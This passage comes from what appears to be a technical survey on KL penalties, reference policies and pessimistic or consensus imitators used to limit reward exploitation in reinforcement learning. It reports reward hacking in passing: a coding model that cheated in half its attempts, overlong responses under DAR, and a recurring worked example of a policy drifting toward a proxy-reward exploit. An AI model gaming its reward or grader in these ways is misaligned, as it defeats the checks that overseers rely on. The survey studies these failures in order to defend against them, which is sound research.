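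*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested these choices by training two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with values of β from 0.05 to 1. Differentiating K1 made several runs unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs with no penalty. Subtracting K3 from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Differentiating K3 was stable, but the correct method, with K1 in the reward, gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on physics, chemistry and biology questions, compared with 16 percent and 4 percent for Llama.

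These comparisons assume that the current policy generated the responses. Large training runs often use responses from a slightly older version, and then none of these four methods gives the correct gradient. Liu's team notes that programs that differentiate the penalty usually don't correct for this. A value of β from one paper may therefore have quite a different effect in another program, so it is safer to compare runs by the divergence they reach.

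### Training without a KL penalty

In 2025, several recipes for training reasoning models removed the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the example of DAPO, an open recipe with rule-based rewards whose developers dropped the KL term to improve performance. This became reasonable mainly because the reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known solution, and that program works equally well on text unlike anything the reference would write. These recipes are therefore close to the case of a reliable reward and a narrow reference.

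The override threshold shows how much the penalty can limit improvement there. If the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy solves it more than half the time only if β is below 0.145. At β = 1, it succeeds only 0.27 percent of the time. Results from Shah's team are consistent with this: lower values of β gave higher scores with both of the stable methods. Removing the penalty also saves computation, because the reference no longer has to score every token.

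The penalty can still be useful with verifiable rewards. Shah's team trained models on responses from versions of the policy 5 to 20 updates old, and a penalty with a β of only 0.005 kept training stable in cases where it was otherwise unstable. The penalty did not have to correct the reward in this experiment. *ProRL* also kept the penalty and relied on resetting the reference policy.

A checker also verifies only what its designers wrote into it. A program graded the coding model in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, and after training without a penalty, the model cheated in half of its attempts. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning before it is honest or readable.

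In 2026, use of the penalty depends largely on the type of reward. It is still common in training on human preferences, but recipes for reasoning and tool use often omit it. Without the penalty, GRPO and PPO still limit how far each update can move the policy from the version that generated the responses, and a short run limits the total change. But the per-update limit moves with the policy, and neither limit pulls the policy back toward the reference.

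Wang and colleagues omit the penalty even with a learned reward. Their algorithm instead measures the KL divergence as the policy drifts from its starting point, and uses it to adjust its estimate of the reward model's error. This avoids holding the policy near a bad reference, but an error in the reference can still distort the measurement.

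## Repairing or replacing the reference policy

When no value of β gives an acceptable policy, developers can change the penalty's reference policy. They can train on the recorded actions without fitting a clone, use the clone only to rule actions out, filter it to favor good actions, or build a more cautious copy. Each option needs something that an ordinary clone doesn't, such as a reliable value function, several independent models or a person who can answer questions.

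### Weighting the recorded actions

AWAC, which Nair and colleagues built after their behavior model fell behind the data, needs no clone. It still aims at the optimum of a KL-limited problem. Let μ be the behavior policy, and let the advantage A(s,a) be how much more total reward an action brings than the policy's average in that state. Maximizing the average advantage under a limit on KL(π||μ) gives

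π*(a|s) = μ(a|s)·exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s),

where β is the penalty weight that corresponds to the limit.

The next step is to fit a neural network π to π*. Minimizing KL(π||π*) would require log μ(a|s) for actions that the network proposes, and therefore a clone. The opposite order, KL(π*||π), equals a constant plus

−E_π*[ log π(a|s) ] = −E_μ[ exp(A(s,a)/β)/Z(s) · log π(a|s) ].

The right-hand side averages over actions that the behavior policy took, and the dataset is a sample of those. AWAC drops Z(s), which changes how much each state counts but not the best policy within a state. It then maximizes

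Σ exp(A(s,a)/β)·log π(a|s)

over the recorded state–action pairs. This is behavior cloning with a weight on each example.

In the state with 100 recorded visits, the four actions occurred 60, 37, 3 and 0 times. If the third action's advantage is 3β higher than the others', each of its three examples gets 20 times the weight of any other example, and the policy takes the actions 38, 24, 38 and 0 percent of the time. A KL penalty toward the recorded frequencies would give the same result. The update therefore avoids the errors of a fitted behavior model but not those of a small sample. The fourth action stays at zero however good it is, and three examples account for 38 percent of the policy's probability. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 100 examples carry as much information as about 19 equally weighted ones.

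AWAC used 25 human demonstrations and 500 trajectories from a clone to train a simulated hand to rotate a pen in 120,000 steps, or 20 minutes of practice. On three real robots, it matched the best alternative before practice and then improved steadily, while the others improved slowly or not at all. Without practice, however, it averaged 50.1 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, slightly below the 51.9 of plain cloning.

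### Penalties that need only samples

A developer can also keep an ordinary reward objective and add the cloning loss on recorded actions as a penalty. On average, this loss equals KL(τ||π) plus a constant, so it penalizes forward KL without needing a copy of τ. TD3+BC's penalty, the squared distance from the recorded action, works similarly.

Like the limit on KL(τ||π) that Papadopoulos and Vouros use, this penalty has no reference error but protects poorly against exploits. It only requires the policy to keep some probability on what the demonstrators did and does not restrict where the rest goes. In the three-action example, suppose the trusted policy never uses the exploit and demonstrations are unlimited. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimal policy still uses the exploit 78.5 percent of the time at β = 1 and 14 percent at β = 4. It stops using the exploit only when β reaches about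 4.7. If the reward model scored the exploit at 10 instead of 5, β would have to reach 9.7.

AWAC's update is safer in this respect, because the reward affects only the weights of recorded actions. If the exploit never occurs in the data, its high score has no effect. This protection ends once the policy collects its own data. If the fitted network uses the exploit once in a hundred responses, those responses enter the dataset with 148 times the weight of an ordinary answer.

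Neither method constrains the policy in states outside the data, which for a language model include most of what it writes. A demonstration covers one path through a response. If the model starts with a different sentence, every later token follows text that no demonstrator wrote. A reference model still assigns probabilities to those tokens, although they may be bad ones. With only recorded actions, the policy's behavior after such text depends on how its network generalizes.

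### Constraining to the support of the data

A KL penalty pulls the policy toward common actions, even if the behavior policy chose them at random. A support constraint instead allows every action with a probability above some threshold and treats all of them equally.

In the three-action example, a threshold of 5 percent applied to the copy rules out the exploit, which the copy uses 1 percent of the time. The best policy then always gives the good answer and earns a true reward of 1, compared with at most 0.38 under any KL penalty toward the copy. But with a threshold of 0.5 percent, the best policy always uses the exploit. No threshold works if the copy gives the good answer less often than it uses the exploit.

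Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a practical version called SPOT. It estimates the behavior policy's density μ̂ with a variational autoencoder and trains a policy that outputs a single action π(s) to maximize

Q(s, π(s)) + λ·log μ̂(π(s)|s),

averaged over recorded states. The exact constraint would require the density to exceed a threshold in every state. SPOT's average allows a very unlikely action in one state if others compensate, and it still prefers denser actions to rarer ones, so it only approximates a support constraint. Unlike a squared distance, though, a good density estimate doesn't pull the policy toward the middle when drivers pass an obstacle on either side.

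| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Ant mazes (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 51.9 | 15.3 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 20.0 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 65.4 |
| SPOT | 85.9 | 59.9 |

SPOT uses the same base algorithm as TD3+BC, so much of the difference probably comes from the density term. Some may come from tuning, because Wu's team chose λ by testing policies in the simulator. After a million steps of online training in the mazes, with λ reduced to a fifth, SPOT's average rose from 61.3 to 94.8, while IQL's rose from 63.1 to 81.7.

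The method still depends on a fitted model of behavior. Replacing the autoencoder with a Gaussian clone lowered performance, especially in the mazes and on data that mixed expert and mediocre runs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior model's accuracy may limit performance, as it does for most methods that constrain the policy.

### Filtering the reference toward good actions

An advantage-weighted behavior model (ABM) is a clone fitted mainly to the better recorded actions, for example only to those with a positive estimated advantage. The algorithm then fine-tunes the policy under a limit on its KL divergence from this clone. The aim is to keep a mediocre demonstrator from limiting how good the policy can become.

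Filtering requires a second estimate, of which actions were good. If the weights are exp(A/η) and the same advantages later serve as the reward, the optimum is

μ·exp(A/η)·exp(A/β) = μ·exp( A·(1/η + 1/β) ),

apart from rescaling. This is the optimum for the unfiltered reference with a smaller penalty weight, so the filter adds no information. It amplifies errors in the advantages just as a smaller β would.

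A filter that discards actions can do worse. In the three-action example, the copy's average proxy reward is 0.35, so a filter based on the proxy removes the ordinary answer and keeps the exploit. Fine-tuning at β = 1 then raises the exploit to 65 percent of responses, compared with 50 percent without the filter. If human raters chose which responses to keep, they would remove the exploit.

Even with filtering, it is also still difficult to fit a model to changing data. Nair and colleagues found that ABM made some progress on the hand tasks but did much worse there than AWAC, though it matched AWAC on a simulated four-legged robot.

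### Combining two references

Some methods penalize distance from two references. Suppose the current policy π_t has a share w of the penalty and the original reference π̂ has the rest. Collecting the logarithms gives

w·KL(π||π_t) + (1 − w)·KL(π||π̂) = KL(π||π̄) + a constant, with π̄ ∝ π_t^w·π̂^(1−w).

Two penalties are therefore equivalent to one penalty toward a weighted geometric mean. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use this result in a method called DAR. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and training raises the log probability of each one with weight

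(π̂/π_t)^(1−w)·exp(A/β),

limited to a maximum value. This is AWAC's update with an extra factor that favors responses the current policy has made rarer than the original reference did.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAR beat its starting point in 92.4 percent of comparisons on summarization and two dialogue tasks, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. GRPO reached 85.2 percent and PPO 78.8 percent. Most of DAR's lead over GRPO came from summarization, and the two were nearly equal on the harmlessness task.

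He et al. also report that DAR achieves higher reward at a given KL divergence. However, they measure DAR's divergence from the mixed reference, which moves with the policy, and the other methods' divergence from the original reference. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DAR stays closer to the original reference.

When a new reference is mixed with an old one, the effective penalty weight can fall only to (1 − w)·β, which is 0.005 with w = 0.9 and β = 0.05. With w = 1, the original reference drops out and nothing limits the total change. He and colleagues tested this case and found reward hacking. The responses became needlessly long, and 8 percent never reached an end marker.

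The copy's error remains in π̂, so DAR doesn't bring the reference closer to the trusted policy. A second reference can help only if it contains separate information about τ, and even then it matters how the two are combined. For example, one copy might use the exploit in 1 percent of responses, while the other uses it once in a million, as the trusted policy does.

| Reference built from the two copies | Exploit in the reference | Exploit after fine-tuning at β = 1 |
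|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5% | 33% |
| Geometric mean | 0.01% | 1% |
| Minimum | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) prove that penalizing KL divergence from several models pools their predictions, using an average for forward KL and a geometric mean for reverse KL. Either way, one model can raise the probability of a response even if the others don't. Taking the minimum instead keeps a response's probability low if any model assigns it a low probability.

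### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose such a minimum as the answer to their theorem on novel situations. The imitator comes from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It weights models of the demonstrator as a Bayesian mixture does. After a history h, it keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the more probable ones. If M is the set it keeps, it gives action a the probability

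π̂(a|h) = min ν(a|h), over all models ν in M.

The theorem assumes that the trusted policy τ is always in M. The minimum can't exceed any member of the set, so π̂(a|h) ≤ τ(a|h) for every action and history. Multiplying over steps gives π̂(y) ≤ τ(y) for every sequence y. Then log(π/π̂) is at least log(π/τ) on every sequence, and averaging over sequences from any fine-tuned policy π gives

KL(π||π̂) ≥ KL(π||τ).

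Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator never does something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and so does every policy with finite divergence from the imitator. The proof doesn't depend on the reward, so the guarantee holds however wrong the reward model is.

The assumption holds with probability at least 1 − α/w(τ), where w(τ) is the trusted policy's prior weight. The developers don't know the trusted policy, so they have to estimate this weight and set α well below it. The trusted policy must also be one of the models, and a human demonstrator's policy is unlikely to match any of them exactly.

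In the alarm example, after 20 quiet hours, the model that always continues has a weight of 0.998, the one that overrides once the alarm sounds has 0.002, and the random one has about one in a million. With α = 0.001, the imitator keeps the first two. They agree until the alarm sounds, and then each gives zero probability to the other's action. The minimum of their probabilities is therefore zero for both actions, so the imitator asks the operator what to do. A Bayesian mixture would instead give "override" a small probability that fine-tuning could amplify.

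With α = 0.01, the imitator would drop the second model and keep pressing "continue" without asking, which would be a mistake if the operator meant to override. If the second model is the true one, α would have to be 0.00001 or less to guarantee a 99 percent chance that it stays in the set.

### Asking for help

The imitator's probabilities usually sum to less than one because the lowest probability for each action can come from a different model. In the earlier example, the four actions occurred 60, 37, 3 and 0 times. If the plausible models are those whose probabilities lie within 95 percent confidence intervals for these counts, the lowest plausible probabilities are about 0.50, 0.28, 0.01 and 0, which sum to 0.78 before rounding. The imitator asks for help the remaining 22 percent of the time. With 10,000 visits in the same proportions, it would ask about 2 percent of the time.

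The fine-tuned policy should be able to ask too. If the imitator's probabilities sum to 0.99 at every token, a policy that always acts diverges from it by at least 0.01 nats per token, or 2 nats over 200 tokens. If the models disagree completely, as they do when the alarm sounds, the divergence is infinite. A policy that can ask avoids this divergence. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving no reward for an episode that stops without an action, so that the policy acts whenever its KL budget allows.

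Requests become rarer with experience. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[ Σ θ_t³ ] ≤ |A|·α⁻³·(24/w(τ) + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. The sum runs over an unlimited future, so the probability of asking has to approach zero. The number of requests may still grow forever. If θ_t were 1/√t, the cubes would sum to 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Reducing α by a factor of ten makes the set of models more likely to include the truth but also makes the bound a thousand times larger.

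In a small test, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million models of the human agent, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. At one point, the plausible models gave a certain recommendation probabilities from 11 to 44 percent, so the imitator used 11 percent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the human agent an average of about 487 times, on fewer than 5 percent of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation. None of the simulated clients quit in 20 runs. The theorem's bound is far looser than these results, since it limits the sum of cubes only to about 10⁵⁰ if the models have equal prior weights.

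Requests would be much more common in long texts. If the models leave 1 percent of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator will make at least one request in 87 percent of 200-token responses. The models would need to agree much more closely for the imitator to be useful for writing.

### Ensembles and consensus

No one can maintain weights over every plausible model of a human writer. The obvious substitute is to train several networks and take the minimum of their predictions. This works only if, for each bad action, at least one network gives it no more probability than the trusted policy does. But the networks may share a mistake, and the minimum would then preserve it. Cohen and colleagues call an ensemble a possible step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they wouldn't rely on one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations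 of the data.

Narang and colleagues train each model on data from a different source to try to make the models' mistakes differ. For each possible next token, they take the lowest probability across the models, then rescale these values to sum to one. They generate new training responses from the resulting distribution and fine-tune a fresh student model on them, so only one model has to run afterward.

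In one test, both sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught its own unwanted opening word. The student kept the joke in 94 percent of 320 responses and never used either opening word. A harder test used four models that had all learned to classify requests, up to three of which had also learned to give harmful medical advice. Here the researchers used a variant that keeps the starting model's probability unless the other models all change it in the same direction. The students classified 86 to 88 percent of requests correctly, compared with 66 percent for the starting model. They gave harmful medical advice in 2.5 to 5 percent of responses, even when three of the four sources had learned to give it.

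Requiring unanimity also removes useful behavior that any one source lacks. When only three of four sources taught the joke, the minimum produced it in none of 128 responses. Requiring agreement from three sources restored it in 104. But the same rule allowed bad medical advice in 36 of 80 responses when three sources taught that advice.

Rescaling removes the model's need to ask, but it weakens the guarantee. If the unscaled minimum sums to Z at some token, rescaling multiplies each probability by 1/Z. The new reference can then exceed the trusted policy by up to that factor, even if one of the models is perfect. With Z at 0.99 throughout, this adds at most about 2 nats over 200 tokens. Z is likely to be smallest in unfamiliar situations, where the guarantee matters most. The student is also a new clone with its own errors. Narang's team tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown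 how well such a student would work as a reference during reinforcement learning.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that can decline to answer instead of rescaling the probabilities. It picks one of k models at random, draws a complete response and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the models agree. In its strictest form, the acceptance probability is the lowest probability that any model gives the response, divided by the models' average. With one attempt, the algorithm returns each response with exactly the minimum probability, as the pessimistic imitator would. With R attempts, it returns each response with at most R times that probability, so the bound increases by at most log R nats.

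Consensus sampling keeps a guarantee without any rescaling, but different models rarely give much probability to the same long response. When Narang's team applied it to the models with different opening words, it declined every request.

### Widening the clone instead

A pessimistic reference is a poor choice when the reward is reliable and the clone is already too narrow. Posterior behavioral cloning (Wagenmaker et al.) suits that case better. It averages over plausible demonstrators instead of taking the minimum.

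The researchers also tested it on 16 simulated kitchen tasks, with 2,000 trial runs for fine-tuning and the same choice among several sampled actions.

| Pretraining | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with uniform noise | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Posterior cloning | 23.5% | 63.4% |

On a real robot arm, with 10 demonstrations and 100 trial runs, fine-tuning raised a plain clone's success at putting corn in a pot from 3 of 20 attempts to 5 of 20. It raised the posterior clone's success from 7 of 20 to 13 of 20.

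The posterior clone's benefit seems to come from offering more actions to choose from, not from gathering better data. On a simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker's team varied which clone collected the trial runs and which proposed actions afterward. Using the plain clone for both gave 68 percent success. Using the posterior clone only to propose actions raised this to 83 percent, while using it only to collect data lowered it to 29 percent. The team leaves open whether the method would help language models.
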